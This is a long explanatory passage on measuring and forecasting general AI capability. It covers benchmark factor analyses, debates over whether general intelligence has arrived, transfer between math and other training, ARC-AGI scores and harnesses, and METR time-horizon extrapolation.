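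Another of the paper's arguments rests partly on an artefact of the method. After removing the largest component from the five benchmarks, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and took this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general ability. But the five benchmarks had almost equal weight in that component, so whatever is left of a model's scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above average on one benchmark has to be below average on others. For five benchmarks with similar variances, this alone produces an average correlation of −0.25. The fact that some pairs stayed positive is more informative. Competition math still correlated with graduate-level science, and grade-school math with writing short programs.

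### Zhu's test on a 2026 leaderboard

Zhu adjusted for release date on a larger and newer set of models, and added a test of prediction. Zhu took the data from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, which runs every model in the same harness. On 6 July 2026 it listed 548 configurations, each one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Of these, 421 had scores on enough benchmarks to include.

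The analysis covered twelve benchmarks. Eight tested academic knowledge, scientific coding, and the ability to handle long documents and follow instructions. The other four, which Zhu calls economic, imitate paid work. GDPval rates answers to professional tasks by comparing them in pairs, and Terminal-Bench v2.1 requires a model to complete tasks through a computer's command line. In τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, a model must use software tools to handle a simulated user's requests while following a set of policies. The main results come from only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

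Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds in advance, so that nobody could choose a threshold to suit the results. This safeguard is weaker than formal registration because the only evidence of the timing is the computer's own file record, which shows that the plan preceded the data by 59 minutes.

Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and parallel analysis kept only one factor. A single factor accounts for all of the common variance by definition, so Zhu extracted three factors to measure the largest one's share, which was 74.5%.

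The models' positions on this factor tracked their release dates, which accounted for about half of the variation. After Zhu removed the trend over time from every benchmark, the factor's share of common variance fell by 14.9 percentage points, to 59.6%. The plan required a fall of at least 15 points, so the hypothesis failed. The 0.1-point shortfall is unimportant because the threshold came from a misreading of Kearns's results. The uncertainty in the estimate matters more, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7 points. When the analysis included only one configuration for each of the 89 models, the fall was 24.1 points.

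| Study | Adjusted for | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and poetry example | Release date | Correlation | 0.8 | 0 |
| Kearns | Model size | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Release date | Average correlation | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Krakauer | Release date | Largest component's share of variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | Largest factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |

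Parallel analysis still retained a common factor after adjusting for release date. Release date therefore explains part of the common factor, possibly a large part, but probably not all of it. For example, if release date accounts for half of the variation in each of two benchmarks that correlate at 0.79, they will still correlate at about 0.58 among models released at the same time ((0.79 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5).

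What remains after Zhu's adjustment for date may be a real shared ability, or it may have other causes. For example, a developer with a large budget can improve a model's chemistry and poetry separately, making it better at both than its contemporaries. Zhu also removed only a straight-line trend, so part of the effect of date could remain if it followed a curve. However, the adjustment also removes real progress. If a single improvement in training methods made every later model better at everything, removing the trend would hide that improvement.

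Zhu next tested whether the economic benchmarks formed their own factor, which would suggest that they measure something other benchmarks do not. Only one factor remained after the adjustment, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate one. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded substantially on the same one. But AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge, also loaded on that factor, and its loading (0.69) was higher than those of τ²-Bench (0.50) and τ³-Banking (0.54).

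The prediction test gave a different result. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted the models' scores on it from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factors. The average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 81%. The typical error was 0.47 standard deviations with the average and 0.43 with three factors. Squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), a small improvement but unlikely to be due to chance. Three factors also did better on seven of the eight other benchmarks, so the advantage was not specific to economic tasks.

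These figures come from linear learners, which predict a score by adding up weighted inputs. The result reversed with tree learners, which sort the models into groups through a series of yes-or-no splits. Using three factors instead of the average increased the squared error by 0.23 with one kind of tree learner and 0.18 with another. We have good reason to trust the linear results more, because the tree learners fitted the data worse than the linear ones when given only the average, and 96 models are few for such flexible methods. But the plan had not specified which learner to use, and the disagreement between methods weakens the evidence for several dimensions.

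The two tests can disagree because a consistent difference between models may be too small for parallel analysis to count as a factor but still large enough to improve a prediction. A model's average score on existing benchmarks is a good guide to how it will compare with other models on a new benchmark of the same general kind, and its particular strengths add a little information.

However, when Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed among the predictors, as did Terminal-Bench Hard, a close relative of Terminal-Bench v2.1. This made the prediction easier. Hiding all of these benchmarks at once would show how well academic scores alone predict performance on tasks that resemble paid work, but the study did not do this.

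### What a common factor does not show

Correlations measure whether models keep the same order from one benchmark to another, not how high they score. Suppose five models score 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on a math test, and 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% on a physics test. The correlation is 1, but the best model fails 95% of the physics test. In Zhu's data, most scores on CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems, were also close to the bottom of the scale. A forecaster who knew only that a model led on the common factor could correctly guess that it would do better than most others at physics, but be badly wrong to call it good at physics.

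A common factor also describes only the kinds of task included in the analysis. Zhu left out the one benchmark that used images because too few models had scores on it, so the main results give no evidence about vision. Many everyday abilities, such as handling objects, do not appear on language-model leaderboards.

A correlation across models also does not show that training one skill improves another. In the invented example, a model that scores one point higher than another in chemistry will on average score 0.8 points higher in poetry. But if a developer gives one model extra chemistry training that raises its chemistry score by one point, its poetry score does not change, because nothing in the example connects the two skills directly. Wealthy schools likewise tend to have both good laboratories and good sports grounds, but a new laboratory does not improve the sports ground. To find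 out whether training one skill improves others, researchers have to train a model on one task and test it on others. The correlations are also a poor guide to the other abilities of a model whose high score comes from practice on one benchmark, because they describe models that improved on many tasks at once.

Psychologists have debated a version of this question for over a century. They broadly agree that scores on mental tests correlate, but disagree about why. Some follow Spearman in believing that one underlying ability causes the correlation. Others think it arises because each test draws on many small processes, and different tests share some of them. Krakauer treats the question as open for language models too, which might share a way of solving problems or might only have learned from much the same text.

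### Ranking intelligence on a single line

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, object to any scale that ranks all intelligent beings from less to more intelligent. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. An intelligence is more general the wider its range of goals and environments. There are too many possible goals and environments to list, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. They write that one formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another, about as plausible, would give a very different number.

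The choice of formula matters less when abilities correlate more strongly. If twelve tests all correlate with one another at 0.8, a scale that averages six of them will correlate at 0.96 with a scale that averages the other six. If the tests correlated at only 0.1, the two scales would correlate at 0.4. Benchmarks for language models are much closer to the 0.8 case, so most reasonable formulas should rank these models similarly on such tests.

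The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that even human abilities correlate well, citing the psychologist Howard Gardner. But in the research that Krakauer reviews, correlations between human mental tests are overwhelmingly positive, and general factors from different sets of tests correlate at above 0.95. These tests, however, leave out much of what Chilson and Schwitzgebel count as intelligence, including grasping objects with five fingers and responding to other people's emotions.

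Their argument is strongest for comparisons between machines and people. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it can be far better than humans at some tasks and worse at others, sometimes within a single field. Studies that compare only language models cannot rule this out. If every model has the same weakness, it lowers all their scores without changing their order, so it does not affect the correlations. A model could rank first on the ECI and still fail at something most adults find easy.

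Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply their conclusion to sceptics as well as enthusiasts. Researchers have made image-recognition systems misidentify objects by changing pictures in ways people cannot see, and some critics took these errors as proof that the systems did not really understand the images. The philosophers compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. They argue that a high IQ test score likewise does not justify assuming that an AI system has broad abilities.

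This is a sound warning against generalizing from one kind of task to all of them, but a result on one benchmark can still be evidence about another. If scores on two benchmarks correlate at 0.79, one accounts for about 62% of the variance in the other (0.79 × 0.79). That helps someone choose between two models, as long as the new task resembles those in the studies and neither model has had special training.

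### The dispute over whether general intelligence has arrived

In a 2026 essay in Nature, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they define general intelligence as ability across several domains, such as math, language and practical reasoning, with strong performance in each. They do not require a system to be perfect, master every task, work like a human brain or surpass humans.

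Their evidence comes in three tiers. At the lowest, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few humans ever make. Chen and his colleagues think that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that this is as much as we ask of people. In Chen's words, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". (LLMs are large language models.)

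The essay's case is stronger than an inference from a single exam because the tiers include many kinds of task. But it judges machines by the same kind of evidence as people, and a few hard exams reveal less about a machine's other abilities than about a person's. High correlations between benchmarks also mean that a long list of good results contains less independent evidence than its length suggests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* makes this criticism of current testing after finding its single factor, arguing that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

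Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that the essay mistakes performance on tasks for general intelligence and makes its case only by weakening the term. Artificial general intelligence originally meant flexible competence across many situations, including new ones, and they see no evidence that models meet this standard. They cite medical studies in which models remained accurate when important information was missing, probably by using shortcuts, but became unstable after minor changes to the questions.

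They also argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the pictures were new to them, but this did not show that pigeons could reason flexibly about anything else. In a more recent study, language models often gave the same ratings as people when judging the reliability of news sources. But when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models remained confident.

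The argument about processes fits badly with the definition that Quattrociocchi and colleagues defend. They cite Legg and Hutter's account of intelligence as an ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments, which concerns what a system can do rather than how it does it. By that standard, an unfamiliar process is a defect only if it leads to failures elsewhere, as the news study suggests it might. A system that agrees with people about clear cases but does not recognise when it has too little evidence will be less reliable wherever evidence is often scarce.

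Their economic evidence is less convincing. They mention an estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and reports that only a minority of firms have seen meaningful returns. But firms can take years to reorganise around a new technology, however capable it is, so small early returns are weak evidence about what models can do.

Part of the dispute is about what "general intelligence" means. Chen and his colleagues use what an individual person can do as the standard, while their critics require reliability in unfamiliar situations. Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat general intelligence as a matter of degree, so whether it has arrived depends on where someone sets the threshold.

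Researchers can investigate the rest with evidence, without agreeing on a definition. They could take models that have reached the expert tier, as Zhu did with models on a leaderboard, and try to predict their scores on tasks outside the original set. Medical cases with missing records and news stories with conflicting sources would be good choices, because the critics expect models to fail on them. The researchers would have to report how many cases each model got right as well as its rank, since a model can rank first and still be wrong most of the time.

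## When a gain on one task carries over to another

Correlations between benchmarks cannot show whether training one skill improves another, so researchers also study transfer, which is improvement on one task caused by training on another. If transfer is strong, improving a model's math also improves many of its other abilities without separate training. But if it is weak, every new ability needs its own data and training, and success in math is poor evidence that other abilities will soon improve.

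### A general method and a general system

In 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which used one algorithm to reach superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. A neural network estimated which moves in a position were promising and who would probably win, and a search program used these estimates to choose moves. AlphaZero played many games against itself, and the results trained the network to make better estimates. DeepMind's researchers supplied the rules of each game but no examples of human play.

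DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network from scratch for chess, shogi and Go. The chess network could not play Go, and nothing it had learned shortened the Go network's training. AlphaZero's success was good evidence that its general training method would work on other games with fixed rules and a clear winner, but it was no evidence that learning one game helps a network learn another.

A language model is a single network that does many tasks, but developers pretrain it on one, predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. The journalist George Musser describes one argument for why this task leads to so many others in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google suggests that language is "AGI-complete", because a system cannot predict words well without learning grammar and a good deal about the world. For example, a model will predict the next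 word of "She left the ice in the sun and it" more accurately if it has learned that ice melts. On this view, even the first large language models were general, though barely articulate.

The argument explains how one network can attempt so many tasks, but it does not show transfer between them. The pretraining text already contains translations, recipes, proofs and computer programs, so a model may have learned each skill from its own part of the text. Researchers usually use the stage after pretraining to test whether more training in one skill improves the others.

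### Training on answers that a program can check

In that later stage, developers often use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a math problem with a numerical answer or code that has to pass a set of tests. In a common version called GRPO, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each attempt then gets a score relative to the group:

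relative score = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, no attempt differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

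The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally and a reliable check that is easy to run. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, gives similar conditions for automating a field with current reasoning models: the base model must know enough about the field, and the field must provide exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. The paper predicts that further gains will follow investment, because collecting the knowledge and building the checks is expensive. Faulty tests, which distort scores on coding benchmarks, also make training less effective, as *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) points out.

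Gains may concentrate in math and code, where a program can check the answers, because no program can check in the same way whether a eulogy is moving or a business plan is sound. This concentration is harder to notice because benchmarks are also easiest to run when a program can mark the answers. A forecaster who averages many benchmarks may be looking mostly at the tasks that are easiest to train models on.

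### Training on math alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 publicly available models tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that succeeded in math failed to transfer their gains to other fields. The models differed in size, design and training data, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same set of about 47,000 math problems. One copy learned by imitating a larger model's worked solutions, limited to those with correct answers. Another learned by reinforcement, with a reward only for a correct final answer.

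| Test (% correct) | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning (average of four tests) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

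Reinforcement on math raised the coding score by 11 points and the science score by 15. Imitation raised the science score almost as much and did slightly better than reinforcement at planning, but it lowered the coding score by 8 points. It also badly damaged abilities that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation.

Huan and colleagues measure transfer with an index: the average proportional gain on other tests divided by the average proportional gain in math, times 100. The reinforcement copy scored about 80 for other kinds of reasoning, but most of that came from the planning test, where the untrained model got only 10.7%. Without that test, the index falls to about 15 for reinforcement and about zero for imitation. A base model often scores very low because it doesn't format its answers as the scorer expects, so part of a large jump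 may come from learning the format. The finding that imitation did damage is more reliable, since the damage appeared on all four of the tests that need little reasoning.

The researchers attribute the difference to how much each method changed the model. They asked both copies to write a resignation email, then checked how the original model would have ranked the same words. The ranking differed for 14 words or word fragments in the reinforcement copy's response, compared with 158 in the imitation copy's. The 158 included "Wait" many times, which the imitation copy had learned to write from long solutions to math problems.

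### What carries over

Later experiments mostly support the contrast between imitation and reinforcement learning. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, that learned to find counterexamples to mathematical statements and then took ordinary math tests. On GSM8K, where the model already formatted its answers correctly before this training, it scored 83% before training, 82% after imitation and 88% after reinforcement learning. The transfer was only from one kind of math to another. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026), models that learned math by imitation did not generalise to coding, and those that learned coding did not generalise to math.

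*Post-Reasoning* (2026) reports an exception. After imitation training on math alone, models improved in 25 of 30 comparisons on tests of science, general knowledge and varied reasoning. However, changing the prompt without any training gave some of the same benefit. The trained models beat the prompted ones in only 18 of 30 comparisons, and a fair coin lands heads at least 18 times in 30 tosses about 18% of the time.

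It is less clear what reinforcement learning transfers. *When Domains Interact* (2026) describes using GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base on math, science, logic or puzzles. The model's score on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, rose by about 20 percentage points whichever subject it was trained on, though math helped most and puzzles least. If training on puzzles can do this, the model probably already had much of the mathematical ability, and training made it use that ability more reliably. Its logic and puzzle scores rose mainly when it was trained on logic and puzzles.

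*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found a similar asymmetry between checkable and open-ended tasks in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with a second model grading the answers, improved math and coding almost as much as training on checkable math problems did. But training with an automatic check improved open-ended answers only up to a point, and further gains required the grading model. Forecasters usually infer success on everything else from success on checkable problems, which is the direction that worked less well here.

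A gain can also come from a different source than it seems to. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) describes small models that learned by answering questions while a stronger "teacher" model corrected them. Practice on coding or science questions improved their math, even though they saw no math questions. The teacher's corrections had passed on its mathematical ability, so the result is not evidence that learning to code makes a model better at math.

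A skill may transfer only in part. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on artificial tasks improved math scores on average. Models carried over a better approach to the structure of a problem, such as keeping track of a full set of divisors, but still needed training in math to do the steps well.

Most of the models in these experiments had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems are thought to have. Gains might carry over more in larger models. But the experiments show that a developer can produce a large gain in math with little or no gain elsewhere, so a forecaster cannot tell from a math score alone how much else has improved.

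### Skill and the efficiency of learning

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed that tests of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, instead of how skilled it already is. A developer can make a system highly skilled at almost any one task by giving it enough practice or built-in knowledge. AlphaZero, for example, played tens of millions of games against itself to master chess. If one student learns a new card game in ten hands and another needs ten thousand to reach the same standard, they end up equally skilled, but the first learns much more efficiently. Joscha Bach, another researcher quoted by Musser, similarly thinks current models should not need to read the entire internet.

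A fair comparison has to allow for what each learner already knows. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that people can generalise from a few examples partly because evolution and experience have given them strong expectations about how the world works. Chollet's tests therefore try to rely only on knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as the fact that objects persist and can block one another.

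The first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on grids of up to 30 by 30 coloured squares. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a grid before and after some change, and the test taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one kind of puzzle, the first grid contains several shapes and the second contains only the largest, and a person soon sees that the rule is to delete the others. The next puzzle has a different rule, so memorising this one doesn't help.

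The winner of a 2020 competition on the first version of the ARC-AGI test solved about 20% of the private puzzles by having a program search through combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5%. Late that year, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model did very well on the test, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). The ARC Prize Foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. People needed about 300 seconds for an average puzzle in the new version, compared with 30 seconds in the first.

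*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives 24% as the top score in the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2. Commercial models were already ahead in December 2025, when ARC Prize verified 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system that the company Poetiq had built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% by July 2026.

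The foundation does not think these gains came entirely from better learning. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions and train on the ones that worked, repeating this until the model has seen millions. *ARC-AGI-3* describes evidence of some such preparation, whether intentional or not. Testers gave Gemini 3 the grids as numbers, without mentioning the name of the test or any colours, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, matching the colour code in ARC puzzles. This is good evidence that its training included ARC material, but it does not show how much that material raised its score.

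A very narrow system can also do well on ARC-AGI-1. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data alone, that solved about 76% of the test's public puzzles. It scored as well as much larger reasoning models despite having no other abilities, but reached only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. The company reported these results itself, and the public puzzles are easier to do well on than the private ones.

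### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026, the foundation released a test made of small video games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, rules or goal, so the player has to discover them by acting and watching what changes. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Of the 135 games, 110 are private, and the foundation made these harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

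The score depends on how many actions the player takes:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an AI system that needs 20 scores 25% for the level. A system scores zero on a level it does not finish, and it can earn only a little extra credit for beating the baseline. In a game with five levels, the last counts five times as much as the first, so a system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and fails the last two scores 40%.

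The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, not that an average person would score 100%. The foundation also changed its baseline soon after release. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37%, measured against the second-best human player. The foundation's April revision used a player nearer the middle, and the best score at release became 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6.

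Scores stayed close to zero for several months. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. They then rose quickly:

| Reported | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
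| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the foundation's annual results.

### Why the same model gets two scores

The two harnesses differ in what the model keeps between moves. Under the standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations so that they fit in the model's memory.

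OpenAI began to investigate because GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics but did badly at simple puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that much of this apparent failure of transfer was due to lost memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.3% with the two settings turned on. That is nearly five times the official 7.8%, but OpenAI described the gain as a tripling, so the two scores probably do not come from the same games.

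Some harnesses contain all or much of the solution. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. According to The Decoder, Chollet disallows harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general settings that every customer can use.

The provider adapter passes that test, and it helped across the private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores at six levels of reasoning effort, which ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. Astra could evidently work out the games at every level of effort, and it scored lower on the standard harness mainly because it lost track of what it had worked out. The human players kept their memories between moves, so the adapter is arguably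 closer to the human test, though the standard harness is fairer for comparing companies.

### The claims of general intelligence

Musser reports that OpenAI said artificial general intelligence may have arrived or become imminent with Astra's release in September 2026. Its launch page quoted Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

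ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It pointed out that, at the launch, it had said a near-perfect score would not prove general intelligence. The headline of Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* had suggested something stronger, but in the article Chollet claimed only that a rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI. His claim is consistent with ARC Prize's statement, since a result can be strong evidence of progress without proving that AGI has arrived.

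Matching humans in the number of actions is also a narrower result than matching them in learning. The score does not count computation, and Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game before bonuses. More importantly for Chollet's definition, the score counts only moves made during the test, not the practice before it. A model that had trained on a million similar games could solve a new one in very few moves and still be an inefficient learner.

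### When a test built to resist preparation is nearly solved

Keeping the games secret prevents a model from memorising solutions, but its developer can still generate thousands of games in the same style and train the model on them. The foundation tries to exclude models trained this way from its official leaderboard, but it cannot inspect the training data of commercial models.

Testing a model on similar games from someone else can help detect this kind of preparation. Guanghan Ning tested Claude Opus 5, whose developers had known the ARC-AGI-3 format while building it, on Witness, his private collection of puzzle games. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it wrote out the hidden rules before making a move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below the older model.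 Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, while ARC Prize credits the model's ARC-AGI-3 score to stronger reasoning. These explanations could both be right, and the Witness results can't show what data Anthropic used. The same comparison would be valuable for Astra because its score was so much higher.

Specialised systems have also done well on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with 72.56%, using a system built for the contest. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of general capability than it seemed when every system scored below 1%. But Astra is a general-purpose model that OpenAI's customers also use for coding, writing and math, so its success at unfamiliar games, unlike Deep Blue's win at chess, adds to existing evidence of breadth.

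The result is most useful for testing sceptics' predictions about what such models could not do. ARC Prize admits it had expected action efficiency to keep separating humans from AI even after AI systems could finish the games. Anyone who argued in March that current methods could not learn the rules of an unfamiliar game as quickly as a person now needs a different argument. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they do not represent the complexity of the real world.

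The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether systems can invent new ideas. Its first scores will be more informative than later ones because developers will not yet have seen the format.

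## Extending a capability trend into the future

Percentage scores are a poor basis for long-range forecasts because they stop at 100%. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose so fast in 2026 that extending the trend would soon put them above 100%. METR's time horizon is a length of time, so it has no upper limit, and METR has calculated it for models going back to 2019. Forecasters can draw a line through these results and extend it as far as they like.

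Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". People often share the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. That would follow only if the trend continued and also applied to those workers' jobs.

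### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, such as writing a function or training a classifier. A program scores each result. To measure how long a task takes people, METR pays professionals to attempt it as quickly as they can. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, about four people typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate.

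The AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

log-odds of success = α − β log₂(*t*)

where *t* is the human time in minutes. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance has log-odds of 0 and an 80% chance has log-odds of about 1.39. A more capable system has a higher α. β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task gets twice as long. Setting the log-odds to 0 gives

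50% horizon = 2^(α/β)

With α = 5.80 and β = 0.585, for example, the 50% horizon is 2^9.9 minutes, or about 16 hours. For the 80% horizon, the log-odds have to be 1.39 instead of 0:

80% horizon = 2^((α − 1.39)/β)

The result is about 2^7.5 minutes, or 3.1 hours. The 80% horizon is shorter because a system succeeds more often on shorter tasks. On the same curve, a 99% horizon would be about four minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, but a headline figure of "16 hours" depends heavily on accepting failure half the time.

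METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns against several other misreadings. The hours describe how hard a task is, and when AI agents complete a task, they usually finish much faster than people. A two-hour task takes a new hire or freelance contractor two hours, but someone who already knew the project would need less time. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that an AI has a 50% chance of solving every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

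### From 16 hours to a work-year

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this suite, so 16 hours is the highest reasonable starting point for a forecast. A work-year of 50 weeks at 40 hours is 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about seven times to reach it (log₂ 125 = 6.97). How long that takes depends on which doubling time the forecaster uses, and METR (2026) published several in its January update.

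| Models in the trend | Task suite | Doubling time (days) | Days from 16 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | New (228 tasks) | 89 | 620 |
| Since 2024 | Old (170 tasks) | 109 | 760 |
| Since 2023 | New | 131 | 910 |
| Since 2023 | Old | 165 | 1,150 |
| Since 2019 | Either | 196 | 1,370 |

METR's original 2025 paper, which covered fewer models, gave a doubling time of 207 days. At that rate, it would take about 1,440 days. Counting from May 2026, when METR added the last model to this version of its chart, the fastest rate leads to January 2028 and the slowest to April 2030. A later correction to METR's method made little difference to the trends. Poleg, who tracks the results file, gives doubling times of 129 days since 2023 and 188 days for the whole series.

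The starting year matters so much because it reflects an assumption about what drives progress. A forecaster who starts in 2024 assumes that whatever sped up progress around then will keep working, while one who starts in 2019 treats the recent speed as a temporary departure from a slower trend. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures that seemed to coincide with the release of reasoning models in 2024, which gives the later start some support. But if those gains came from raising spending on reinforcement learning from a very low level, growth should slow once such training takes up a large share of developers' budgets, and forecasters could not see this in the trend line until the slowdown began.

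The forecast also depends on which tasks are in the test. When METR updated its suite, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 then fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower early values and higher later ones made the trend steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR attributes this to new tasks with a slightly different spread of difficulty. The two trends also used slightly different sets of models, but the forecast for a work-year moved about 240 days earlier mainly because the test had changed. Even on the new suite, the 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, which puts the work-year between 750 and 1,120 days away.

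All these forecasts assume a constant rate, which can be too slow as well as too fast. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 reviewing the company's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the overall acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, though it considered that figure very uncertain. A forecast that extended the earlier rate would have allowed two years for gains that took about one. But Anthropic had most of the evidence that METR found most useful removed from the published report. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement.

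### What the arithmetic assumes

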